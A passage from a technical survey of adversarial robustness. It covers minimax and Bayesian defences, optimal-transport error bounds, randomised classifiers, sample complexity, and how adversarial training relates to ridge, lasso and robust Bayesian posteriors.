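The robust classifier in the table is minimax about the attack and Bayesian about the label. A defender who doesn't trust her estimate of $p$ can be minimax about both. She then uses the threshold 0, which has an attacked error of 6.7% in each class, so her overall attacked error is 6.7% for any $p$. The least favourable class prior is one half.

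A third class makes the problem harder. Dobriban and colleagues place classes at $-\mu$, $0$ and $\mu$, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. Without an attacker, the defender picks the most probable label for each input separately and assigns inputs near zero to the middle class. Under attack, whether an input is misclassified depends on the labels she assigns to all nearby inputs. In their example, she does better by never predicting the middle class. In such problems, the best classifier can change abruptly with a tiny change in the attacker's budget.

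### Bounds that hold for every classifier

Bhagoji and colleagues extended the two-class argument to any data distribution. If a positive and a negative example lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, the attacker can move both to the same point, and any classifier then gets at least one of them wrong. If 10 positive and 10 negative images contain seven such pairs with no image in common, every classifier makes at least seven errors in 20, or 35%.

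Optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one probability distribution onto another, gives the best such bound. Let a pair cost 0 if the attacker can make its members coincide and 1 otherwise, and let $C$ be the lowest average cost of pairing the whole positive class with the whole negative class. For equally common classes, Bhagoji and colleagues proved that

$$\text{smallest achievable error under attack} = \frac{1-C}{2}.$$

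In the image example, if seven pairs is the most one can find, then $C = 0.3$ and some classifier does achieve 35%. In the Gaussian example $C$ is about 0.866, which gives 6.7% again.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, found a simpler proof and let the attacker use any attack channel that never exceeds the budget. Against a fixed classifier, a random attack is no stronger than the best deterministic one. They also showed that such an attacker is equivalent to one who shifts each class's distribution by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, which measures the longest move needed to turn one distribution into another. If only the average move is limited, the attacker is at least as strong, because he can move some inputs less and others more.

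Bhagoji and colleagues computed these bounds for real images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three standard sets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They compared the bounds with adversarially trained networks under a Euclidean budget. The networks did worse than the bounds, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Beyond a budget of 3.8 for digits and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, adversarial training no longer converged.

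A large gap doesn't prove that a better network is achievable, because the optimal classifier in this calculation only has to separate 4,000 known images and could do so by memorising them. The bound is more informative when it is high, because then no defence can work at that budget.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes from similar formulas that practitioners should do ordinary training on attacked data. That works for the Gaussian classes, where the defender can write down the least favourable attack in advance. In general, though, the most damaging attack depends on the classifier, so the defender may have to keep recomputing it as the classifier changes.

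### When somebody has to randomise

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The threshold at 0 and the attack that moves every input towards it are such a pair. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, call this equilibrium trivial, because the attacker moves even inputs whose predicted label he cannot change.

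Suppose instead that the attacker incurs a small penalty for each move. With $\mu=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, he moves only the positives between 0 and 0.5 to just below 0, and the negatives between $-0.5$ and 0 to just above 0. Any input the defender receives between 0 and 0.5 is then negative, and any input between $-0.5$ and 0 is positive. If she swaps her labels in those two intervals, her error against this attack falls from 6.7% to 0.6%. But if the attacker then exploits the swapped labels, her error rises to 15.9%.

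The apparently pointless moves had prevented this by bringing positives from between 0.5 and 1 into the strip above 0, where they outnumbered the negatives, so swapping the labels didn't help. Pinot and colleagues proved that once the attacker is penalized for the number of inputs he moves, or for how far he moves them, no equilibrium exists in which both sides play deterministically. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers then does better. In their 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10, a mixture kept 55% accuracy under PGD, against 42% for adversarial training. These figures are upper limits on robustness, since a stronger attack might lower them.

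Randomising doesn't always help the defender. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the attacker's moves carry no penalty, and the defender can use any classifier. If the attacker moves a positive and a negative example to the same point, and the defender answers "positive" there with probability $s$, she errs with probability $1-s$ on the first and $s$ on the second. These sum to 1 for any $s$, so randomising cannot beat the transport bound, which a deterministic classifier already reaches.

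Choosing at random can help a defender whose choice of classifiers is limited. Suppose she has two networks, and for a certain image one perturbation fools only the first and another fools only the second. If she commits to either network, the attacker succeeds. If she picks between them with equal probability for each input, he succeeds half the time, and he can guarantee that rate by randomising between the two perturbations. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) generalises this case, showing that when both sides may randomise, the minimax and maximin values agree and approximate equilibria always exist. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture of classifiers attains the lowest worst-case risk.

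The attacker's random strategy is a least favourable attack channel. A Bayesian defender who believes the attacker uses that channel, or any other, never needs to randomise, because the average of two errors is never below the smaller one. Randomising only protects her against an attacker who would otherwise predict her choice.

### How many examples does robust learning need?

So far the defender has known the class means. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples she needs to learn them. They considered $d$ features, a mean vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$ and noise $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. At a suitable noise level of this order, one labelled example is enough for a clean error below 1%. For a constant maximum-norm budget $\epsilon$, order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for a robust error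 below 1%, and every learning algorithm needs at least order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

Their lower bound is a Bayesian calculation. They draw $\theta$ from a standard normal prior. After $n$ examples, the posterior over $\theta$ is normal with mean

$$\bar z = \frac{\sum_i y_i x_i}{n+\sigma^2}.$$

The posterior predictive distribution for a new positive input is centred on $\bar z$, and for a new negative input on $-\bar z$, with the same spread. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\epsilon$, an attacker who has seen the training data can subtract $\bar z$ from the positives and add it to the negatives. The two classes then have identical distributions given the data, and every classifier is wrong half the time. Averaged over the prior, the error is therefore at least

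$$\frac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}\;\max_i |v_i| \le \epsilon\right],$$

where the $v_i$ are $d$ independent standard normal variables. As a lower bound on a Bayes risk, it also bounds the minimax error from below, so Schmidt and colleagues need the prior only as a calculating device.

For example, with a million features, $\sigma = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, one training example gives a clean error of about 0.6%. Even with four, every learning algorithm has an average robust error of at least 30%. If the defender knew $\theta$, her robust error would be practically zero, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning.

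This bound counts only cases where the attacker makes the classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the exact lowest average error under a normal prior, including cases where the attacked classes are merely hard to tell apart, which removes the logarithmic gap. Dan and colleagues used no prior and measured the excess error, meaning the learner's robust error minus that of a defender who knows the distribution. They found that its minimax value is of order $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$, where $r = 2(\mu-\epsilon)/\sigma$ in the notation of the one-feature example. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, an attack budget of $\epsilon=0.5$ lowers $r$ from 4 to 3, which multiplies the excess error by roughly 2.4 but leaves its dependence on $d/n$ unchanged.

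The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always $+1$ or $-1$. The defender can round each attacked feature to the nearer value, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. In their experiments, a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of handwritten digits a network needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

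Two results from 2026 seem to contradict the need for more data. Both use the VC dimension $v$ of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that order $v/\alpha$ examples, plus a term for the desired confidence, suffice for a robust error of $\alpha$ if some classifier in the set has no robust error. The best earlier bound was exponential in $v$. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved the same result by a different method and also covered the case where every classifier in the set has some robust error. Their rates match those for learning without an attacker, whatever perturbations the attacker is allowed.

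Both methods train many robust classifiers on random subsamples and take a majority vote. A single classifier may fail even when $v = 1$, because it can have a weak spot near almost every input. But different subsamples produce different weak spots, so most of the classifiers are right about any given altered input. Averaging over models therefore helps here, but only because each model was already trained against the attack. It can also take a lot of computation. Montasser showed that the number of training runs may have to grow exponentially with $v$, however many examples the learner has, although for linear classifiers it need only grow in proportion to $v$. Both proofs assume that each run finds the lowest worst-case training error exactly, which adversarial training with PGD does not guarantee.

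The new rates and the result of Schmidt and colleagues are compatible because they take the maximum over different sets of data distributions. For linear classifiers $v$ is about $d$, so the least favourable distribution requires order $d$ examples even without an attacker. The Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues require only one example without an attack and order $\sqrt d$ examples under attack. An analysis over all distributions doesn't show this increase, because it already allows for order $d$ examples. A defender who has good reason to think her data resemble the Gaussian classes learns more from the narrower analysis.

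Learning can also require fewer examples if the classifier only has to resist most perturbations, though an attacker can still exploit the rare ones left out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a set of classifiers for which resisting all but a small share of perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting every perturbation can take far more.

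### An average or a guarantee

If the defender in the two-class example with 90% positives thinks that a share $q$ of inputs will be attacked, she should minimise $(1-q)$ times the clean error plus $q$ times the attacked error. For $q = 0.1$ and an attack budget of 0.5, her best threshold is $-0.58$, between the two thresholds in the table. Its error is 1.22% without an attack and 3.48% under one, so she loses little by choosing either analysis.

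The choice matters more with a budget of 1.5. The minimax threshold is then $-2.20$, and the defender labels almost everything positive. Her error is 5.8% without an attack and 9.9% with one, while the ordinary threshold of $-0.549$ gives 1.2% and 18.4%. Of these two, the minimax threshold has the lower average error only if more than about 35% of inputs are attacked. A defender with good evidence that attacks are rare should reject the minimax threshold. A defender without such evidence can still rely on it to keep her average error to at most 9.9% for any $q$, as long as the budget and the Gaussian model are right.

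## Which prior does adversarial training resemble?

Adversarial training returns a single value of $\theta$ without the defender stating a prior. But in linear regression, the attacker's best move has a simple formula, and the resulting loss is much like the one a Bayesian minimises when her prior favours small parameters. The resemblance is useful, but it is incomplete because the prior she would need depends on the data.

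### The attacked squared loss

Suppose the defender predicts a number $y$ by $x^\top\theta$, and the attacker can add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ to $x$. The residual changes from $y - x^\top\theta$ to $y - x^\top\theta - \delta^\top\theta$, so the attacker affects the loss only through the single number $\delta^\top\theta$. With a Euclidean budget, he can give it any value between $-\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$ and $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$, and he reaches the two ends by moving $x$ along $\theta$. With a maximum-norm budget, he shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its parameter, and the range extends to $\pm\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1 = \sum_j |\theta_j|$. Either way he picks the end that enlarges the residual:

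$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\big(y - (x+\delta)^\top\theta\big)^2 = \big(|y - x^\top\theta| + \epsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

The norm on the right is $\|\theta\|_2$ for a Euclidean budget and $\|\theta\|_1$ for a maximum-norm budget. For example, with $\theta = (3,4)$, a residual of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the squared loss rises from 1 to $1.5^2 = 2.25$ under the Euclidean attack and to $1.7^2 = 2.89$ under the maximum-norm attack.

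With $r$ for the residual, the attacked loss expands to

$$r^2 + 2\epsilon\,|r|\,\|\theta\| + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the last is a penalty on large parameters, which a prior could supply. The middle term does not have the form of a log prior, because it multiplies the residual by the size of $\theta$, and a log prior depends on $\theta$ alone.

The middle term also makes this loss nearly the reverse of Huber's, because the linear term dominates when $|r|$ is small and the quadratic term when it is large. Adversarial training therefore protects against small shifts in the inputs but not against outliers in $y$.

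### Ridge, lasso and their priors

Ridge regression minimises $\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$. If the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the solution is the posterior mean under a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ for each parameter. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equivalence, which it calls classical. The lasso replaces the penalty with $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$ and sets many parameters exactly to zero. Its solution is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\|\theta\|_1/b}$ with $b = 2\sigma^2/\lambda$. The posterior mean under the same prior, however, generally has no zeros.

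So a Euclidean budget points towards ridge and a Gaussian prior, and a maximum-norm budget towards the lasso and a Laplace prior. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved an exact version of the second link for a different attacker. Theirs has a separate budget $c_j$ for each feature, which he can spread over the training examples as he likes. If $X$ is the matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, he can change column $j$ by any vector of Euclidean length up to $c_j$. The worst he can do is

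$$\max_{\Delta}\|y - (X+\Delta)\theta\|_2 = \|y - X\theta\|_2 + \sum_j c_j|\theta_j|.$$

The adversary cannot do more damage than this, by the triangle inequality, and reaches this maximum by changing every column along the residual vector. If the adversary instead has one budget for the whole matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, the penalty becomes a multiple of $\|\theta\|_2$.

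The error term in this formula is not squared. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, calls the formulation essentially equivalent to the lasso, and with equal budgets $c$ the two do have the same solutions when the penalties match. But the matching lasso penalty is $\lambda = 2c\,\|y - X\hat\theta\|_2$, which depends on how well the solution $\hat\theta$ fits the data, so even with equal budgets nobody could specify the corresponding Laplace prior before seeing the data.

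Ordinary adversarial training limits the change to each example, so it bounds each row of the matrix. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found conditions under which it still has a lasso or ridge solution. If every $y_i$ is positive, every feature has mean zero, and $\theta$ is small enough that no prediction exceeds its $y_i$, then no residual is negative, and the average residual equals the average of $y$ for every such $\theta$. The middle term is then a constant times $\|\theta\|$, which is an ordinary penalty. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, the match holds approximately under weaker conditions.

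Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. As they varied the adversarial budget $\epsilon$ and the penalty $\lambda$, maximum-norm adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable parameters. Euclidean adversarial training closely followed ridge, except at large budgets. The adversarial estimate is exactly zero once $\epsilon$ reaches a threshold that depends on the data, while the ridge estimate only approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows.

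The choice between the two priors matters most when there are many features. A Gaussian prior gives a vector of 10,000 parameters of 0.01 each the same density as a vector with one parameter equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, because both have Euclidean length 1. But a maximum-norm attacker with $\epsilon = 0.01$ can shift the first model's prediction by 1 and the second's by only 0.01. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) derives conditions under which adding features drives the ordinary test error to zero while the error under attack grows without limit.

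### Two observations that no prior can match

A model with one parameter and two observations is enough to show that adversarial training is not Bayesian inference with a fixed prior. Both observations have $x = 1$, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The two norms are equal when there is one parameter, so the example covers both kinds of perturbation budget.

Suppose first that $y$ is 1.5 and 0.5. For $\theta$ between these values, the attacked loss is

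$$(1.5 - 0.8\,\theta)^2 + (1.2\,\theta - 0.5)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 3.6/4.16 \approx 0.865$. Least squares would give 1. Ridge gives $2/(2+\lambda)$, so a Gaussian prior with $\lambda = 0.311$ produces the same estimate.

If $y$ is 1 both times, the attacked loss is $2(|1-\theta| + 0.2|\theta|)^2$. Lowering $\theta$ from 1 by a small amount $h$ raises the residual by $h$ but reduces the attacker's effect by only $0.2h$, so the minimum is at $\theta = 1$. Ridge with $\lambda = 0.311$ still gives $\theta = 0.865$.

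No other prior matches adversarial training on both data sets either. If the errors are normal with known variance, the likelihood depends on the two observations only through their mean, which is 1 in both data sets. Any prior over $\theta$ therefore leads to the same posterior for both, while adversarial training gives two different answers.

The matching penalty in the first data set has two parts. While $\theta$ lies between the two observations, the absolute residuals sum to 1, and setting the derivative of the attacked loss to zero gives

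$$\lambda = n\epsilon^2 + \frac{\epsilon\sum_i |r_i|}{|\theta|} = 0.080 + 0.231.$$

The larger part comes from the middle term and grows with the residuals. If the two values of $y$ are 2 and 0, the mean is still 1, but the adversarial estimate falls to 0.769 and the matching $\lambda$ rises to 0.6. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the estimate more when the data are noisier.

A Bayesian who doesn't know the noise variance behaves similarly. More scatter in $y$ suggests noisier measurements, so she gives her prior on $\theta$ more weight. She also has a prior over the variance, so the argument from the mean no longer applies and her posterior can differ between the two data sets.

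This dependence on the residuals makes the adversarial budget easier to set than a lasso penalty. To get the usual guarantee on prediction error, a lasso user must set a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which she rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a comparable guarantee for maximum-norm adversarial training with a budget that doesn't depend on the noise level, because the residuals in the middle term already scale with the noise. On genetic data from wheat, they set the budget with simulated noise, and adversarial training performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

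Exact fits like the one in the second data set also occur in larger problems. When there are more parameters than observations, many values of $\theta$ fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest norm for every budget up to some positive threshold. In their simulation with 60 observations and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. Ridge reaches a perfect fit only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior who allows for any noise will not fit such data exactly, even though adversarial training with a small budget may.

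The matching prior is easiest to see in how the defender can compute the estimate. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker perturb a transformed version of the input, which gives the same formula for flexible nonlinear functions. They compute the estimate by repeated ridge regression. After each fit, they give an example with residual $r_i$ the weight $1 + \epsilon\|\theta\|/|r_i|$ and set the penalty per example to $\epsilon^2 + \epsilon\,\overline{|r|}/\|\theta\|$, where $\overline{|r|}$ is the average absolute residual. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) applies similar reweighting to linear models. Each round is a valid Bayesian calculation with a Gaussian prior, but the prior and the assumed noise of each example come from the previous fit to the same data.

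Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, reached a similar conclusion about training by stochastic gradient descent, in which the defender updates $\theta$ after each new example. For Gaussian inputs and a Euclidean budget, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty that changes during training. If training converges, the result is a ridge solution whose penalty depends on the solution itself. So a matching Gaussian prior exists in this setting, but the defender can identify it only by solving the problem.

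If the defender minimises absolute rather than squared errors, the middle term disappears and the attacked loss is $\sum_i |y_i - x_i^\top\theta| + n\epsilon\|\theta\|$. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) includes this among the cases where guarding against the worst change is the same as adding a penalty. For a given $n$, adversarial training then gives the posterior mode under Laplace errors and a fixed prior, but that prior still depends on $n$.

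### Random noise and the size of the sample

Suppose the defender replaces the attacker with random noise, adding to each input coordinate an independent disturbance with mean zero and variance $s^2$. This is a simple attack channel. The middle term averages out, because the noise is as likely to reduce a residual as to enlarge it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - (x+\xi)^\top\theta)^2\big] = (y - x^\top\theta)^2 + s^2\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

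Summed over $n$ examples, this is exactly ridge regression with $\lambda = ns^2$. With $s = 0.2$ and two observations, $\lambda$ is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.962 for both data sets. Random noise therefore shrinks the estimate less than the attacker does when the data are scattered, and more when a line fits them perfectly.

The penalty $ns^2$ grows with the sample, whereas a fixed prior has a fixed $\lambda$ that matters less as data accumulate. Take 200 observations at $x = 1$, half with $y = 1.5$ and half with $y = 0.5$. Random noise still gives an estimate of 0.962 and adversarial training still gives 0.865, but the prior with $\lambda = 0.311$ now gives 0.998. To reproduce the adversarial estimate, the defender would need a prior with $\lambda = 31.1$, which has a hundredth of the variance. Like the least favourable prior for a proportion, this prior depends on the sample size, so it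 is hard to interpret as a belief about $\theta$. But more training data does not weaken an attacker who can alter every new input, so the defence should not fade as the sample grows.

A statistician who uses adversarial training only to avoid overfitting can let the budget shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so that the estimate approaches the truth as $n$ grows. With a fixed budget, the estimate generally doesn't, as the example with 200 observations shows.

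### A posterior built from the attacked loss

A defender who wants a whole distribution over $\theta$ can put the attack into the loss and keep her prior separate. Bayes' rule is also the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $\rho$ over $\theta$, the posterior for a prior $\pi$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[-\log p(D\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi),$$

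where $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \int \rho(\theta)\log\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta$ measures how far $\rho$ departs from the prior. If she replaces the negative log-likelihood with some other loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta, D)$, the minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta,D)}\,\pi(\theta)$.

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use as the loss the largest negative log-likelihood that the attacker can cause on each example. For normal errors and a Euclidean budget, their robust posterior is

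$$q_\epsilon(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(|y_i - x_i^\top\theta| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2\Big)\,\pi(\theta).$$

With a flat prior, its peak is the adversarial training estimate. They also prove upper bounds on its expected loss on new data.

The method extends to other exponential families, a class that includes the normal distribution, the Poisson for counts and the Bernoulli for yes-or-no outcomes. If $\eta = x^\top\theta$ is the family's natural parameter, the negative log-likelihood is $\phi(\eta) - y\eta$ plus a term without $\theta$, where $\phi$ is a convex function specific to the family. The attacker can shift $\eta$ by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$. The loss is convex in $\eta$, so it is largest at one end of this range, and the defender can find the worst case by evaluating the loss at both ends and taking the larger value. For counts, $\phi(\eta)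 = e^\eta$. If the predicted mean is 2 events and 2 occur, the loss is 0.61. Raising $\eta$ by 0.5 increases the loss to 0.91, while lowering it by 0.5 increases the loss to 0.83, so the attacker raises $\eta$, which makes the predicted count too high.

The robust posterior is not quite an ordinary posterior. For normal errors, the exponential of minus the attacked loss is not a probability density for $y$, because it integrates to $2\Phi(-\epsilon\|\theta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is less than 1 unless $\theta$ is zero. Dividing by this integral gives a proper likelihood and leaves one factor per example to multiply the prior. The robust posterior is therefore the Bayes posterior for that likelihood and the prior

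$$\pi(\theta)\,\Big[2\Phi\big(-\epsilon\|\theta\|_2/\sigma\big)\Big]^n,$$

rescaled to integrate to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the factor for a parameter vector of length 1 is 0.92. After 100 examples, the implied prior disfavours such a vector, relative to zero, about 4,000 times as strongly as $\pi$ does. This prior again tightens as the sample grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the defender could instead normalise the likelihood first and apply Bayes' rule as usual, but they chose the version whose loss is easy to compute.

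### Seven data sets

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the robust posterior with the ordinary Bayes posterior on seven public regression data sets, using an attack budget of 0.1 for both fitting and testing. They scaled every variable to variance 1, so the attacker could move one feature by a tenth of its standard deviation, or several features by less. The prior was normal with variance $1/d$ for $d$ features. They repeated each fit with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of the negative log-likelihood on the test data.

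| Data set | Attacked loss, Bayes posterior | Attacked loss, robust posterior | Reduction | Larger standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.2539 | 1.2178 | 0.0361 | 0.015 |
| Air Foil | 1.2194 | 1.2175 | 0.0019 | 0.008 |
| Air Quality | 0.9826 | 0.9792 | 0.0034 | 0.003 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0552 | 1.0469 | 0.0083 | 0.008 |
| California Housing | 1.1910 | 1.1769 | 0.0141 | 0.005 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.9996 | 0.9945 | 0.0051 | 0.008 |
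| Wine Quality | 1.2696 | 1.2627 | 0.0069 | 0.008 |

The robust posterior has the lower attacked loss on all seven datasets, which would be unlikely if the choice of posterior made no difference. The reduction is more than twice the larger standard deviation for Abalone and California Housing, but about the same size as the spread or smaller for the other five. If both posteriors were evaluated on the same random splits, the differences between them may vary less than these standard deviations suggest, so the smaller gains could still be real.

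Even where the robust posterior clearly helps, it removes only part of the loss added by the attack. On Abalone, the attack raises the Bayes posterior's loss from 1.159 to 1.254, and the robust posterior removes 38% of that increase. On California Housing, it removes 20%.

The robust posterior also raises the loss on clean data, from 1.159 to 1.173 on Abalone and from 1.119 to 1.127 on California Housing. A defender who cares about average loss would therefore prefer it only if she expects the attacker to alter more than about 28% of inputs on Abalone or 34% on California Housing. Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that Bayesian models may not always face the severe trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen elsewhere, since the robust posterior sometimes had the lower clean loss too. With this prior, its clean loss was lower on Auto MPG and Wine Quality, but only by 0.0003 and 0.0017,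 which is far less than the spread.

The results also depend heavily on the ordinary prior. When Sabanayagam and colleagues reduced its variance to $1/100$, the Bayes posterior's attacked loss on Abalone fell from 1.254 to 1.222, close to the robust posterior's 1.218 under the wider prior. Its clean loss was 1.166, lower than the robust posterior's 1.173. They describe the robust posterior as consistently more robust under this prior too. However, the Bayes posterior had slightly lower attacked loss on Air Foil and Auto MPG, though the differences were within the spread.

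A narrower Gaussian prior over the parameters, with no model of the attack, achieved almost 90% of the gain on Abalone but only about a third on California Housing. California Housing has 20,640 examples and Abalone has 4,177, and a fixed prior has less influence in a larger sample, while the attacked loss applies to every example. The data sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot establish sample size as the cause, but the difference is in the direction expected from the algebra.

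## How can beliefs about the attack be built into training?

The robust posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues has a prior over the parameters, but it assumes that the attacker always chooses the most damaging perturbation within the budget. A defender with more specific beliefs about the attacker can average over an attack channel instead of taking a maximum. Several training methods do this, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the most damaging perturbations and whether they keep a posterior over the parameters.

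### A likelihood averaged over attacks

Arce and colleagues imagine that each training input $x_i$ passed through the attack channel before it received its label. The label therefore depends on the altered input $x'$ and on $\theta$. The defender never sees $x'$, so she averages over it:

$$\bar p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\, p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx'.$$

With a prior $\pi(\theta)$, the robust posterior for $N$ examples is then proportional to $\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^N \bar p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$.

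The story is fictitious, since the training data are clean and a real spammer edits a message that is already spam, but it is useful because it favours parameters that give the known label to the versions of a message that the channel is likely to produce. Suppose the channel turns a message into one of two versions with equal probability, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the first version and 0.1 for the second. The likelihood of that label is the average, 0.5.

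At prediction time, the defender takes the received input $x'$ as it is and averages her forecasts over the robust posterior. She doesn't need a model of how inputs are distributed, though she would need one to infer the original input from $x'$. Nearly all the extra computation therefore happens during training. In the digit experiments of Arce and colleagues, the slowest of their training defences took 4.7 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training.

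Strictly speaking, $\bar p$ is a likelihood only if the channel ignores the label, and most attacks depend on it. PGD, for example, uses the true label. Suppose a classifier's probability of spam ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 over the permitted versions of a message. If the message is spam, the worst attack lowers that probability to 0.3. If it is legitimate, the worst attack raises it to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the correct label. The values of $\bar p$ for the two labels then add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Arce and colleagues use label-dependent channels in their experiments, so there they approximate something closer to a Gibbs posterior, which is built from a loss, than to an ordinary Bayesian posterior.

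### What Jensen's inequality changes

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network. Arce and colleagues use variational inference, which picks the best approximation $\rho$ from a simple family of distributions. Theirs gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. The result is a Bayesian neural network, meaning a network with a probability distribution over its weights in place of single values. The best $\rho$ maximises

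$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi).$$

The logarithm of an average is awkward here, because a few sampled attacks give a biased estimate of it. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. Arce and colleagues therefore move the logarithm inside and maximise the lower bound

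$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi).$$

Random draws of weights and attacks now give unbiased gradients, but the objective has changed. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average logarithm is $-1.20$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Suppose a second value of $\theta$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 for both versions. The averaged likelihood is higher for the first value (0.5 against 0.45), but the bound is higher for the second (0.45 against 0.3, expressed as probabilities). The bound penalises parameters that do well against some attacks and badly against others, and it equals the original objective only when the label's probability is the same for every attack.

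The gradients show the same shift. The averaged likelihood weights each sampled attack in proportion to the probability that the model already gives the correct label, so 90% of the weight falls on the version the model classifies correctly. The bound weights the two versions equally, while adversarial training would put all the weight on the version that fools the model.

Suppose that in linear regression the channel adds independent noise of variance $s^2$ to each input coordinate, and the errors in $y$ have variance $\sigma^2$. The averaged likelihood is then normal with variance $\sigma^2 + s^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, so when the parameters are large, input noise can account for a large residual. The bound instead adds $s^2\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the squared residual, which is the same ridge penalty that random noise produced earlier. With $\sigma = s = 1$, a parameter vector of length 2 and a residual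 of 3, the negative log-likelihood is 1.7 under the average and 6.5 under the bound, omitting the same constant from both.

Using the bound simplifies computation, but it also changes the posterior. Maximising the bound over all distributions gives the Gibbs posterior whose loss is the average attacked loss, whereas Sabanayagam and colleagues used the largest. A defender who fears attacks may well prefer this objective to the original, but the resulting posterior is no longer the one she derived from her beliefs. Arce and colleagues also describe an estimator for the original objective, with a bias that disappears as the number of sampled attacks grows.

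### From the average attack to the worst one

Adversarial training returns in two steps. The first is the one-point channel described earlier, which always produces the most damaging version of each input, $x_i^*$. Jensen's inequality then loses nothing, and the log posterior is $\log\pi(\theta) - \sum_i L(\theta, x_i^*, y_i)$ plus a constant. The second step is to replace the posterior by its peak. The defender then solves

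$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i) - \log\pi(\theta),$$

and with a flat prior the last term is constant, which leaves ordinary adversarial training.

A defender can also undo either step without the other. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, undo only the first. They keep a single value of $\theta$ and give the attacker a distribution over perturbations. His prior is uniform over the permitted ball, and he reweights it by the exponential of the loss:

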